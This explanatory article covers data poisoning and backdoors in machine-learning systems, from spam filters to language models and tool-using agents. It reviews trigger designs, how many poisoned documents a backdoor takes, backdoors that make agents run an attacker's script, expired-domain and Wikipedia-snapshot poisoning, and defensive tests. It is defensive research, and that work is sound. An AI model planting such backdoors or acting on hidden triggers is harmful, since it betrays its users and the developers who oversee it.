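# How design choices in training and evaluation let attackers degrade AI systems, and how to prevent it

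## How a developer's choice becomes a weakness

Programmers write the procedure a machine-learning system uses to learn, but the system gets its behaviour from examples. A spam filter, for instance, learns from data how to separate spam from ordinary mail. Developers therefore spend much of their effort choosing which data to collect, which to throw away, how the system should learn from the rest, and how to score the result. Every such choice favours some inputs or outcomes over others. This is unavoidable and usually harmless, but it becomes a security problem when an outsider can work out what a choice favours and supply it on purpose.

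### How developers make and judge a model

A large language model (LLM), the kind of system behind chatbots and coding assistants, is a neural network, which is a program with a very large number of adjustable values called parameters. Developers set these in stages. In pretraining, the model repeatedly predicts the next token (a word or a piece of one) in a huge body of text, and the training program adjusts the parameters to make the right token more likely. A taxonomy of attacks on machine learning from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) cites an estimate that a model with 520 billion parameters may need 11 trillion tokens. Developers need more text than people could read, so they scrape it from the public web and rely largely on software to decide which pages to keep.

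Fine-tuning continues training on a much smaller and cleaner dataset, such as questions paired with good answers. In preference tuning, people compare alternative answers from the model and say which is better. Developers often train a second model, the reward model, to predict these judgments, then adjust the LLM so that its answers receive a high predicted reward.

Developers judge the result with benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scorer that turns the system's output into a number. The scorer may compare the output with an answer key for a multiple-choice question, or run the code against tests for a programming task. Free text has no answer key, so developers often use an LLM judge, a second language model with grading instructions. Teams use the scores to decide which data to keep and which version to release.

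Spam filters and similar classifiers need only one stage of training. A developer supplies labeled examples, and the learning procedure searches for a rule that reproduces the labels. Many of the basic results about attacks come from these smaller systems.

### Design bias and the conditions for exploiting it

Design bias is a systematic preference that a developer's choice builds into a system. It can affect which data are included, which patterns the system learns first, and which results count. A filter that keeps only pages with correct spelling has a design bias, and so does an LLM judge that gives longer answers higher marks. The term is neutral. Social prejudice, by contrast, is a tendency to treat people worse because of the group they belong to, though the two can overlap. For example, a spelling rule may discard most of what speakers of a dialect write, and the model then serves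 them badly.

An attacker may also make prejudice worse. NIST describes subpopulation poisoning, in which the attacker picks a set of examples that share certain features and corrupts the model's results for all of them. The attacker needs little knowledge of the model, but must plant more examples for a larger subpopulation. If the features picked out people of one region or religion, the attack would make the model discriminate against them. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (Natanzi and Tang, 2026) therefore lists fairness as a separate security objective, alongside the traditional confidentiality, integrity and availability.

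An attacker can exploit a design bias when they can predict what the design choice favours, they can change something it governs that training or evaluation will read, and the developer's checks do not cover the place where the damage occurs.

SpamBayes, a free spam filter, met all three when Nelson, Barreno and colleagues attacked it in 2008 in *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*. The filter scored each word by dividing the share of spam messages that contained the word by the sum of that share and the share of legitimate messages that contained it. A smoothing step pulled the scores of rare words towards a default. The filter then combined the scores of the most informative words into a score for the message and compared this with two thresholds. All of this was public, so an attacker could predict how the filter would behave. The researchers assumed an organisation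 that regularly retrained the filter on the mail it received, so anyone who could email the organisation had write access to the training data.

The attack was to send spam stuffed with ordinary words. For example, a word that occurs in 10 of 5,000 legitimate messages and 1 of 5,000 spam messages has a score of 0.09 before smoothing, which indicates legitimate mail. Adding 101 spam messages that all contain the word raises its score to 0.91. In the experiment, adding 101 attack messages to a training set of 10,000 made the filter so inaccurate that most users would have gained nothing by keeping it. Checking the labels would not have helped, because the attack messages really were spam.

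Nelson and colleagues report a weakness in their own attack that illustrates the third condition. When attack messages made up 2% of the messages, the version built from the vocabulary of Usenet discussion groups contained about 6.4 times as many tokens as the whole original training set. A developer would therefore be much more likely to notice the attack by counting tokens than by counting messages.

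Removing any one condition weakens an attack, but some removals weaken it more than others. Keeping the design secret is probably the least dependable defense, because attackers can develop an attack without knowing the design. NIST describes poisoned samples that attackers generate against a substitute model and then use on the real one.

### What attackers are after

General degradation, also called an availability attack, reduces a system's overall performance. The flood of ordinary words did this to SpamBayes. The victim will notice the damage, which suits a spammer, because a user who turns off a useless filter sees all the advertising. Developers can usually catch the damage too, because it shows up in standard measures of accuracy, as NIST notes.

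Damage to one group or topic is harder to notice, because average accuracy can stay high while the rest of the data is unaffected. Nelson and colleagues imagined a contractor who sends spam containing a rival's name, products and staff so that the rival's bid will end up in the spam folder. In their test on 20 target emails, with 300 attack messages against an inbox of 5,000, an attacker who guessed only 30% of a target's words changed the classification of 60% of the targets. NIST calls targeted attacks "notoriously challenging to defend against" and cites a proof that some damage from subpopulation attacks is impossible to prevent.

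A backdoor is a planted behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. In the BadNets experiments of 2017, as NIST recounts them, researchers added a small patch to some training images and changed the labels of those images to a class of their choosing. The classifier learned to assign any image with the patch to that class. A successful backdoor leaves the model's behaviour close to normal on inputs without the trigger. *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (Fendley, Staley and colleagues, 2025) treats this "clean performance" as one measure of a good attack, so attackers design backdoors to pass ordinary accuracy tests.

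The remaining aim is a false evaluation result, which an attacker may achieve without changing the model, by manipulating the benchmark, the judge or the votes behind a ranking. Natanzi and Tang include evaluation data among the things an adversary may influence. The attacker can be a rival or a developer who wants a higher ranking, and anyone who relies on the result may release or buy the wrong model.

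### Poisoning, prompt injection and accident

Poisoning means deliberately planting or altering data so that a model trained on it behaves worse or as the attacker wants. Fendley and colleagues found that some researchers reserve the word for altered training data, while others also use it when an attacker controls the training and hands over a corrupted model. Natanzi and Tang add that people also speak of poisoned document stores, tool descriptions and benchmarks, so the word alone isn't enough to know where to look.

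Prompt injection targets a model that has already been trained. An LLM receives its instructions and the material it works on through the same channel, so it can follow a sentence in a web page or an email as a command. The same hostile page could inject a prompt if an assistant opens it while answering a question, or poison a model if a crawler collects it for pretraining. Blocking the assistant's access to the page stops the injection, but a poisoned model keeps what it learned even after the page is removed.

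Even data that nobody has tampered with contain mislabelled examples and shortcuts, which are easy patterns that predict the training labels but do not hold in real use. An attacker may later find and use a flaw that nobody planted, as happened to superhuman Go programs. But a deliberate fault can do far more damage than a random one of the same size. Biggio, Nelson and Laskov (2012) measured this difference in *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines*.

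A support vector machine separates two classes by drawing a boundary with as wide a margin as it can. The boundary's position depends on only some of the training examples, chiefly those close to it or on the wrong side of it, and it shifts smoothly as they move. An attacker can therefore calculate the effect of moving one. Biggio and colleagues trained classifiers to tell two handwritten digits apart, using 100 images. After they added one image with the wrong label, the error was 2–5%. They then altered that image's pixels in small steps, each in the direction that most increased the classifier's loss on a separate set of images, and updated the classifier after each step. The error rose to 15–20%. These were example runs on small samples, with high variance between runs. The attacker also knew the training data, an assumption that Biggio and colleagues call generally unrealistic and present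 as a worst case.

### A cut-off that ten messages can move

A simple calculation shows the same mechanism. Suppose a filter scores each message by how dangerous it looks and blocks those that score above a cut-off. The developer has 90 messages that users have marked safe, with a mean score of 2, and 90 bad ones, with a mean of 8, and sets the cut-off halfway between the means, at 5.

An attacker now sends ten messages that score 20 and uses other accounts to mark them safe. The safe mean becomes (90 × 2 + 10 × 20) / 100 = 3.8, and the cut-off becomes (3.8 + 8) / 2 = 5.9. Bad messages that score between 5 and 5.9 pass. The filter would still block the ten planted messages, but the attacker needed them only to raise the cut-off.

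All three conditions hold. The halfway rule is easy to guess, user reports give the attacker write access, and a developer who looks only at the number of messages in each pile will find nothing odd about 100 against 90. The attacker can also easily plan the size of the shift. If planted messages make up a share *p* of the safe pile and score *s*, the cut-off moves by *p*(*s* − 2) / 2, so an attacker can get the same shift from fewer messages by giving them higher scores. Unless the developer caps the scores, a single message scoring about 166 moves the cut-off as far as the ten do.

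The median resists extreme scores because it is the middle value of a sorted list. Adding ten scores at the top moves the middle up by five places, whether those scores are 20 or 20,000. The cut-off then moves less if the genuine scores near the middle are close together. The table assumes that bad scores are spread evenly from 4 to 12.

| Rule and spread of the 90 safe scores | Cut-off before | Cut-off after | Bad messages passing, before | Bad messages passing, after |
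|---|---|---|---|---|
| Means, any spread with mean 2 | 5 | 5.9 | 12.5% | 23.8% |
| Medians, safe scores even from 0 to 4 | 5 | 5.1 | 12.5% | 13.9% |
| Medians, half the safe scores at 0 and half at 4 | 5 | 6 | 12.5% | 25% |

The last row shows that the median doesn't always resist planted messages better than the mean. The scores in that row have a gap in the middle, so shifting the median five places moves it from one clump to the other, and it does slightly worse than the mean. One planted message would have been enough to cause this jump. When scores cluster around a typical value, the median hardly moves. In both cases, the median stays within the range of the genuine scores as long as they outnumber the planted ones.

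Statisticians have long recommended medians for data with stray values. Müller (2000), in *Possible Advantages of a Robust Evaluation of Comparisons*, proposed them for comparing measurements because outliers make means unstable. But medians are less precise on clean data. According to NIST's guidance on statistical measures, the mean is the optimal estimate when the data follow a normal distribution (a bell curve), and the median is less efficient. For large normal samples, the median's variance is about 57% greater than the mean's, so the developer would need roughly 141 labelled messages per pile to match the precision that the mean gives with 90. For evenly spread scores, the median's variance is three times the mean's.

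The median also has a drawback for users. It gives little weight to messages that are few and extreme, so ten genuine ones affect it as little as ten planted ones. If a clinic's ordinary mail about drugs scores high, a cut-off based on medians will adjust for it less than one based on means.

Real detectors have had this weakness. NIST lists attacks on anomaly detectors that define normal behaviour by a centroid, the average of past observations. It also describes a network-monitoring defence that replaced variance, which extreme values inflate, with a measure of spread based on the median.

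### From spam filters to language models

Sources disagree about where data poisoning began. NIST names a 2006 attack on a system that generated signatures for computer worms, while *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) credits Barreno and colleagues, from the group that went on to attack SpamBayes in 2008. The worm-signature system and SpamBayes were both security tools that learned from traffic attackers could send. In 2012, the work on support vector machines turned the search for a harmful example into an optimisation problem, and in 2017 BadNets brought backdoors to neural networks. LLMs gave attackers more opportunities because they learn in several stages, and Zhao and colleagues point out that each stage is a possible point of attack. ITPro's *The hidden cost of data poisoning in machine learning* reports a joint experiment by Anthropic, the AI Security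 Institute and the Alan Turing Institute in which 250 documents were enough to plant a backdoor. The scale of pretraining had seemed to offer some protection, on the assumption that an attacker must control a fixed percentage of the data.

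## Estimating what an attacker could reach and how much it would take

To find where a system is exposed, a developer can start with a table that has one row for each design choice. The columns record who has write access, what resources an attack would require, which test would detect the damage, and who must act on the result. If nobody can fill in the test for a row, the developer would probably not notice an attack on that choice.

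### Listing the choices

The developer has to imagine a specific attack to fill in what it would take and how to test for it. Fendley and colleagues describe an attack by the attacker's decisions: which examples to poison, how to change them so that they carry a trigger, what the model should do when the trigger appears, and whether to supply only data or to train a model and hand it over.

The trigger can be a fixed string, such as an odd word at the end of a sentence, or a feature of the text, such as its sentence structure. Searching the data for odd words will find only the fixed string. An attacker can also alter only the answers in the data, for instance the answers to every question about a political issue. Ordinary users then set off the behaviour by asking about that issue, so the attacker never needs access to the finished system.

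Fendley and colleagues also define six measures of an attack, which help fill in particular columns. Attack success rate is how often the trigger produces the intended behaviour, and efficiency relates that success to the amount of poisoned data, so together they help estimate how much poisoned data an attacker needs. Persistence is how well the behaviour survives further training or a defence, which affects when to test. The other three measures, clean performance, clean label and stealthiness, help identify which tests will miss the attack. A clean-label attack, such as the one on SpamBayes, uses only examples that a person would judge correctly labelled. A stealthy attack gets poisoned data or a poisoned model past automatic detection or human review.

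Almost all published attacks insert or replace text. Fendley and colleagues point out that few researchers have studied attacks that delete text. The write-access column should therefore also cover people who can get pages removed.

Suppose a company is building an assistant that runs commands for system administrators. It pretrains a model on 100 billion tokens of web text and fine-tunes it on 10,000 question-and-answer pairs from 30 contractors. It also buys candidate versions from a supplier and releases whichever version an LLM judge scores highest. The table has a row for each of these choices. The estimates of what an attacker would need in the web page and contractor rows come from experiments in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025).

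| Choice | Who has write access | What an attack would cost | Test that would show it | Who is responsible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep web pages that score above a quality threshold | Anyone who can publish or edit a page the crawler visits | About 250 documents in the final data for a simple backdoor, or 25,000 posted pages if 1% get through | Search for rare strings that recur on unrelated sites; watch the finished model for commands nobody asked for | Head of data |
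| Fine-tune on contractors' answers after reviewing 5% of them | The contractors, and anyone who takes over an account | 50 to 90 pairs, perhaps a few days' work for one contractor | Search for phrases that only one contractor uses, and read every pair that contains them | Head of training |
| Release the version the LLM judge scores highest | The supplier, and staff who can edit the judge's instructions | Very little, if the judge favours long answers | Have people grade a sample of answers of similar length | Head of evaluation |

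An attacker must post more pages than the attack needs, because the crawler will miss some and the filter will discard others. If an attack needs *N* documents in the training data and each posted page has probability *p* of being included, the attacker must post about *N*/*p* pages. The figure of 25,000 pages comes from *N* = 250 and *p* = 1%. Researchers have measured *p* for web comments, but the 1% is only an assumption. A filter that cut *p* to 0.1% would raise the number of pages to 250,000, unless the attacker could tailor pages to pass the filter.

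### How many documents a backdoor takes

In earlier experiments, the attacker controlled a fixed percentage of the training data, such as 0.1%, which is 260 million tokens in a dataset of 260 billion. Souly and colleagues instead fixed the number of poisoned documents and varied the model size and the amount of clean text.

The researchers trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, each on about 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule for using a given amount of computing efficiently. They also trained the two smallest sizes on half and double that amount, so the datasets ranged from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each dataset at random positions. They trained each of the 24 combinations with three different random seeds, for a total of 72 models.

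Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by the trigger phrase and then random tokens. The aim was to make the model write gibberish whenever the trigger appeared and behave normally otherwise. Souly and colleagues chose this backdoor because they could measure it during pretraining, whereas a backdoor that makes a model obey harmful requests shows up only after the model has learned to refuse them. The researchers gave each model 300 text openings, with and without the trigger, and compared the perplexity of what it wrote. Perplexity measures how unpredictable text is to a model, so it is very high for random tokens. If the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50, the text had visibly broken down.

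The attack failed at every model size with 100 documents and succeeded at every size with 250 or 500. In the successful attacks, the trigger raised perplexity by more than 200 by the end of training. The 250 documents held about 420,000 tokens, which was 0.0035% of the smallest model's standard dataset and 0.00016% of the largest model's dataset.

Responses varied across the four model sizes. In the plots that the AI company Anthropic published with its account of the experiment, the smallest model was the last to respond with 250 poisoned documents and ended with an increase of about 240, while the other three reached 400 or more. With 500 documents, all four ended between about 355 and 460. The two largest models began to respond after roughly 100 to 125 poisoned documents, which may be why 100 were too few.

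In a set of experiments that used less compute, Souly and colleagues resumed the training of Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. Success again depended on the number of poisoned examples. Pythia's full training takes 143,000 batches of data, and four batches made up entirely of poisoned examples were enough whether the model had already seen 35,000, 71,000 or 142,000 batches. A poisoned Pythia model scored within about one percentage point of the clean one on standard benchmarks.

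Fine-tuning gave a similar result. Souly and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open chat model, to refuse harmful requests except when a trigger followed them. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples hardly changed the number of poisoned examples the attack needed. They also used OpenAI's public fine-tuning service to teach GPT-3.5 Turbo the switch to German. With 50 to 90 poisoned examples, the attack succeeded more than 80% of the time, whether the dataset held 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples.

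The developer's own settings had more effect than the size of the dataset on how many poisoned examples an attacker needed. The learning rate controls how far each training step moves the parameters. When Souly and colleagues raised it sixteenfold for GPT-3.5 Turbo, the number needed for 80% success fell from 90 to 20. The attack on Llama also worked best when the poisoned examples were spread throughout the data.

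Further clean training weakened the backdoors at very different speeds. In Pythia, they faded slowly over at least 1,700 more steps of pretraining, at a rate that depended on how the poisoned examples had been mixed in. Souly and colleagues compared only three such mixtures and drew no general rule from them. When they put all of Llama's poisoned examples at the start of fine-tuning, the 100,000 clean examples that followed brought the attack's success rate close to zero.

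Training against the specific behaviour worked much faster. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned the poisoned models on German questions with English answers. About 100 examples cut the attack's success rate on GPT-3.5 Turbo to below 30%, and 2,000 brought it close to zero on Pythia. But they knew what the backdoor did, and a developer trying to repair a model this way usually would not.

### Why the number mattered more than the share

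The runs with half and double the usual data are the most useful evidence here because they vary the amount of clean text while keeping the model's size fixed. At each size, quadrupling the clean text had little effect on the attack. The extra text made the poison a smaller share of the data but did not undo what the model had learned from it.

The experiments do not establish why. One plausible explanation, which Souly and colleagues did not test, is that clean text almost never contains the trigger, so it does not train the model to produce anything other than gibberish after the trigger. They note that larger models learn from fewer examples, which could offset the dilution. That may help explain the results across model sizes, but not within a single size.

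They also hypothesize that a model needs a certain number of successive training steps on poisoned data. In the Pythia runs, packing many poisoned examples into a batch made the attack less efficient, which fits this hypothesis because the same examples then take up fewer steps.

In fine-tuning, the number of poisoned examples needed for a given success rate rose slightly with the size of the dataset. Souly and colleagues fitted equations in which this number grows with the logarithm of the logarithm of the dataset's size. On the curve for GPT-3.5 Turbo, a dataset a hundred times larger requires only about five more poisoned examples. The researchers warn that other equations could fit the same results, so the curve is a poor basis for forecasts far outside the range they tested.

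The poisoned share of the data still matters to anyone who looks for poison by reading samples. A larger dataset makes a fixed number of poisoned documents harder to find without making them much less effective. If a contractor plants 60 bad pairs among the 10,000, a random review of 5% of the pairs has a 95% chance (1 − 0.95⁶⁰) of including at least one, although the reviewer must still recognise it. The imagined company's web data comes to 100 million documents at 1,000 tokens each. If 250 of them are poisoned, a reviewer who reads 10,000 at random has only a 2.5% chance of seeing one.

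These results have limits. Anthropic says it is unclear whether the pattern holds for behaviours harder than writing gibberish, such as inserting flaws into code or getting round safety training. The largest dataset tested, 260 billion tokens, is about a fortieth of the 11 trillion that NIST cites for a model with 520 billion parameters. Souly and colleagues also put the poison directly into the training data, so they did not test whether an outsider could get it there.

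Anthropic argues that access was always the attacker's main difficulty, because someone who could guarantee that one web page was included could make the page longer. It also thinks poisoning somewhat favours the defender, because the attacker has to commit to the documents before the defender inspects the data and the model. That advantage depends on the developer keeping the data and having a test that can find the problem.

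### Why general degradation depends on the share

A backdoor adds a rule about a rare phrase. To cause general degradation, an attacker has to make the model worse on ordinary text, where clean examples keep teaching it the right patterns. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, measured how this damage grows. They trained poisoned models alongside clean ones with the same design, amount of data and training schedule, and compared their perplexity on clean text. If ε is the poisoned share of the training data, the relative increase in perplexity roughly followed a power law:

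Δ(ε) = P_poisoned(ε) / P_clean − 1 ≈ C·ε^a

A Δ of 0.04 means the poisoned model's perplexity is 4% higher. C scales the damage, and the exponent *a* sets how quickly the damage grows with the poisoned share ε. Doubling ε multiplies the damage by 2^a. The table shows two illustrative exponents, assuming in both cases that 1% poison raises perplexity by 4%.

| Exponent *a* | Damage at 0.01% poison | At 0.5% | At 1% | At 2% | Effect of doubling ε |
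|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.4% | 2.8% | 4% | 5.7% | × 1.41 |
| 1.5 | 0.004% | 1.4% | 4% | 11.3% | × 2.83 |

The exponent *a* also affects how much damage a filter prevents. Removing half of the poison from a dataset that is 1% poisoned prevents about 65% of the damage if *a* is 1.5, but only 29% if it is 0.5. A developer can estimate *a* by training one clean model and two with known shares of poison, then dividing log(Δ₂/Δ₁) by log(ε₂/ε₁). But Halder and colleagues found that *a* and C both increased with model size and drifted during training, so a small pilot may not predict the damage to a large model.

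A simple argument would give an exponent of 2. At the best parameters for clean data, the loss is level, like the bottom of a bowl. A small share of poison shifts the parameters by a distance proportional to ε, and the loss near its lowest point rises with the square of that distance, so doubling the poison would quadruple the damage. Halder and colleagues prove that this holds generally when the training objective changes smoothly with ε around such a point. An exponent that is not a whole number therefore needs a different explanation.

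Their explanation applies to data in which rare, extreme examples carry useful information. Suppose the learning procedure limits each example's influence to a cut-off τ. A higher cut-off preserves more of the information in rare clean examples but also gives poisoned examples more influence. If the error from cutting off clean data shrinks as τ^(−β) and the error from poison grows as ετ^γ, the two balance when τ is proportional to ε^(−1/(β+γ)). The remaining error is then proportional to ε^(β/(β+γ)). Since damage grows with the square of the error, *a* = 2β/(β+γ), which is less than 2 and need not be a whole number.

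Halder and colleagues also solved a simplified regression problem exactly. For one distribution of extreme values, the exponent was 0.5 when the number of examples stayed in proportion to the number of parameters, and 1 when data were much more plentiful. Their simulations matched these results. The link to language models is less certain because it depends on treating limited training time as the cut-off and on unproven assumptions about the training process. They also warn that the power law may not hold for very small shares, so a developer should not use it to estimate the general damage from 0.00016% poison.

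### Backdoors in models that use tools

A backdoor can do more harm in an agent, meaning a model whose outputs are carried out as actions by a program. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tried to plant a backdoor that would make an agent download and run a script from the attacker's server. The attacker could change the script at any time without changing the model again.

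The models had 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters and were first trained on 100 billion tokens of web text, of which 0.1% was poison. All later training used clean data. It began with fine-tuning on examples, mostly of terminal commands and general questions, then preference tuning for safety. The last stage was reinforcement learning, in which the model tries tasks and a program rewards successful attempts.

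Hu and colleagues tested two kinds of trigger. One was a rare string that an attacker would have to place where the agent will read it, such as on a web page. The other was any file path containing a certain company's name, which a user at that company might type in an ordinary request. The table gives the percentage of test prompts for which at least one of 32 attempts contained the attacker's command. Each figure is the average of three training runs, with the lowest and highest in brackets.

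| Trigger and training stage | 0.6 billion parameters | 1.7 billion | 4 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rare string, after pretraining | 0.4 (0.1–1.0) | 1.1 (0.2–2.9) | 0.4 (0.2–0.7) |
| Rare string, after fine-tuning | 3.1 (0.0–6.6) | 6.8 (0.4–16.0) | 13.1 (5.6–22.5) |
| Rare string, after preference tuning | 3.9 (0.0–8.4) | 6.9 (0.3–16.5) | 13.8 (6.9–24.2) |
| Rare string, after reinforcement learning | 2.1 (0.0–3.6) | 4.0 (0.3–9.4) | 10.5 (3.8–20.0) |
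| File path, after pretraining | 8.0 (3.0–11.7) | 2.9 (1.8–4.8) | 30.2 (1.3–85.0) |
| File path, after fine-tuning | 14.2 (0.2–26.7) | 55.9 (29.2–86.8) | 92.0 (83.8–97.7) |
| File path, after preference tuning | 15.4 (0.3–29.3) | 56.0 (29.6–85.4) | 91.3 (82.5–97.1) |
| File path, after reinforcement learning | 13.1 (0.5–30.6) | 51.9 (24.4–83.5) | 92.7 (87.9–96.7) |

The attack usually looked weak straight after pretraining because the models had not yet learned the conversation format used for the test prompts. Clean fine-tuning taught them that format and revealed the backdoor. A developer who tested only the pretrained 1.7-billion-parameter model would have measured a success rate of about 3%, but the finished agent's was 52%. Preference tuning barely changed the success rate, and reinforcement learning reduced it only slightly in most cases.

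The averages rise with model size, but the ranges are wide. With the file-path trigger, one of the smallest models finished at 0.5% and another at 30.6%. With the rare string, the final ranges of neighbouring sizes overlap. Three runs per size are too few to show how steep the trend is or to extend it to much larger models. Counting the best of 32 attempts also gives higher figures than a single reply would. Hu and colleagues defend this measure by arguing that a deployed agent may meet the trigger many times and the attacker needs only one success.

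The table covers poisoned documents that state the link between trigger and command in ordinary prose. Poisoned documents that imitate a conversation with an agent were much less effective, reaching only 3.2% with the file-path trigger in the finished 4-billion-parameter models. Hu and colleagues suggest that prose teaches the model a belief, which later training does not correct, while imitated conversations teach a response pattern that clean conversations can overwrite. They did not test this explanation directly.

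Ordinary capability tests did not reveal the poisoning. The poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5% on the pretraining benchmarks, and the clean one averaged 58.3%. Poisoned models produced the command on at most 0.06% of attempts when there was no trigger, and clean models never produced it.

This attack used far more poisoned documents than the gibberish backdoor, about 500,000, or 0.1% of the data. Hu and colleagues also tried smaller amounts with the rare string in the 4-billion-parameter model. In single runs, the final success rate fell from 20.0% when 0.1% of the data was poisoned to 0.8% at 0.01%, and was 1.4% at 0.0005%. They attribute the slight rise from 0.8% to 1.4% to chance.

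The smallest share was 2,500 documents, or about 500,000 tokens, which is close to the 420,000 tokens that reliably produced gibberish in the experiments by Souly and colleagues. A developer therefore can't assume that the number of documents needed to produce one behaviour is enough to produce another. The results in the table also can't separate the effect of the number of documents from the effect of their share of the training text, because all those models trained on the same amount of text. A success rate of 1.4% may still be useful to an attacker who can expose many agents to the trigger.

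### Which examples the attacker chooses

Even for a single behaviour, the number of poisoned examples is not enough to estimate what an attack would take, because success also depends on which examples are used. Researchers usually pick them at random from a pool of candidates. In *Pick Your Poison*, Muhamed, Diab and colleagues (2026) tested how much this selection matters in three backdoor attacks on the fine-tuning of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. When they changed only the choice of poisoned examples, keeping their number, the clean data, the trigger and the target behaviour fixed, the success rate ranged from 3% to 80%.

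An attacker can't try every selection, because there are about 10²¹ ways to choose 9 examples from 900. Ranking the examples one by one takes less compute, but it ignores how they work together, so it may miss that two strong examples have the same effect on the model or that two weak ones complement each other.

Muhamed and colleagues instead trained a small language model to predict the success of a whole set of examples from its text. They use its predictions to rank many sets, fine-tune the target model on a few of the most promising, and measure the results. They then add those results to the predictor's training data and repeat. With a few hundred trial runs, this method found sets whose success rates were on average 30 percentage points higher than those of sets chosen by the best methods that rank examples individually.

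The attacker needs a model to practise on and enough computing power for many training runs, although predictions learned from small fine-tuning runs also worked for larger ones. The experiments only covered fine-tuning, so they do not show that fewer than 250 well-chosen documents would be enough in pretraining. But a developer who tests with randomly chosen poison should note in the table that it was random, and assume that a careful attacker could do better.

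### The duty in EU law

Article 15(5) of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to resist attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter their use, outputs or performance by exploiting vulnerabilities. Where appropriate, providers must take measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control attacks that poison training data or pretrained components. The measures must suit the circumstances and the risks.

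The Article doesn't specify how many poisoned documents a system must withstand or which tests to run. A provider therefore has to justify the measures it chooses, and a table of what each attack would take and how to test for it would help. The imagined assistant for administrators would probably not count as high-risk, but a tool for screening job applicants built on the same model generally would.

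The Omnibus, a law amending the Act, postponed these duties. It entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). Article 15(5) now applies from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in Annex III, which include recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to high-risk AI in products that EU safety law already covers.

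## Collecting data from the open web

An outsider who wants to plant even 250 documents in a model's training data has to do it through the web. How hard that is depends on how the developer collects data. Some developers download from a published list of links, some use copies that sites such as Wikipedia make of their own content, and most language-model developers also take pages from a general web crawl.

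### Links whose content can change

Many large image datasets are lists of web addresses rather than collections of images. LAION-400M has about 400 million addresses, each with a caption, and anyone who wants to train on it downloads the pictures from the sites that host them. This saves the maintainers storage costs and copyright trouble. But the maintainers look at each address only once, and someone else may download from it years later.

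*Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) calls the resulting attack split-view poisoning, because the dataset's maintainers and its later users see different content at the same address. The paper studies attackers who buy expired domain names. The new owner can put any picture at the old addresses and does not need to know when anyone will download the dataset.

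The researchers examined ten datasets and found that $60 a year spent on expired domains would often buy control of at least 0.01% of the images, which is about 40,000 pictures in LAION-400M. Older datasets are more exposed. In PubFig, a set of celebrity faces from 2010, 6.48% of the data sat on expired domains, compared with 0.29% in the English part of a LAION dataset from 2022. New datasets can be vulnerable too. COYO-700M took nearly a year to collect, and on its release day an attacker could have bought control of 0.1% of its images for less than $1,000.

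The attack matters only if people still download images from these lists. Carlini and colleagues bought six expired domains for each dataset and logged the requests, returning an error instead of an image. They counted a download only when a single IP address requested at least 90% of the listed images on their domains and those images made up at least half of its requests to those domains. Even by this strict rule, they counted more than 800 downloads in six months.

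Someone who buys a domain can change the pictures it hosts but not their captions, which are fixed in the dataset's list. The attacker can still teach a model the wrong name for a picture by substituting it for pictures whose captions already contain that name. The researchers tested this on their own copy of LAION-400M. For each of ten object names, they took 1,000 pictures whose captions contained the name and replaced them all with one unrelated picture. An image-and-text model trained on the result gave the unrelated picture the wrong name for 60% of the targets, although each group of 1,000 was only 0.00025% of the dataset.

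Carlini and colleagues also looked for signs that someone had already done this. In a dataset of 3.3 million images for which they had the originals, they found one domain that had changed owners and now served different images. The new owner was a domain speculator who answered every request with an advertisement. They found no malicious case in LAION-400M, but there they could check only a sample of domains.

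### What a hash check costs

The maintainers can prevent this by publishing a cryptographic hash of each picture with its address. A hash is a short code calculated from a file, and any change to the file gives a different hash. The downloader recalculates the hash and discards the picture if the two differ. A later buyer of the domain then can't substitute a new picture undetected, as long as the maintainers calculated the hashes before an attack and nobody has tampered with the list.

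However, sites often resize and recompress images, and the hash check discards those too. Of the 3.3 million images whose originals Carlini and colleagues had, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched their hashes. A developer enforcing the check would lose the other 1.8 million, nearly all of them presumably harmless. A perceptual hash tolerates small changes, but an attacker can construct a poisoned image with the same hash as the original.

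This drawback helps explain why hash checks have been only partly adopted. By the 2024 version of the paper, six of the ten datasets came with hashes of their images. Carlini and colleagues had also added a hash check to img2dataset, which made about three quarters of the download requests they logged. But the check is optional, and so are LAION-400M's hashes. Three large datasets released after the paper first appeared had no hashes. A developer who uses one of these datasets in 2026 therefore needs to find out whether the person who downloaded it turned the check on. A copy downloaded without the check may contain replaced pictures even if the maintainers now publish hashes.

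### Snapshots at predictable times

Anyone can edit Wikipedia, but volunteers revert most vandalism quickly. Developers train on snapshots of the site, which keep whatever was on each page when it was copied. An attacker who can predict when a page will be copied can make a bad edit just beforehand, so that the snapshot includes it even if volunteers soon revert it. Carlini and colleagues call this attack frontrunning.

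The English Wikipedia starts a snapshot on the 1st and 20th of each month. The copying takes nearly a day and goes through the articles in a fixed order, and Wikimedia, which runs the site, publishes its progress. From past snapshots, the researchers could predict when the software would copy most articles to within about half an hour. An attacker who edits too late misses the copy, and one who edits too early gives volunteers time to revert. If the attacker shifts every edit by an amount *a* from the predicted time, the share of edits that end up in the snapshot is at least

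A(a) = average over all articles of [1 − r(a)] × b(a)

Here r(a) is the chance that someone reverts the edit before the copy, and b(a) is 1 if the edit certainly comes before the copy and 0 otherwise. The best value of *a* gave 6.5%. This is a cautious estimate, because the researchers calculated r assuming the latest plausible copying time and b assuming the earliest. They made no edits themselves and took the speed of reversion from 18 months of Wikipedia's public edit history.

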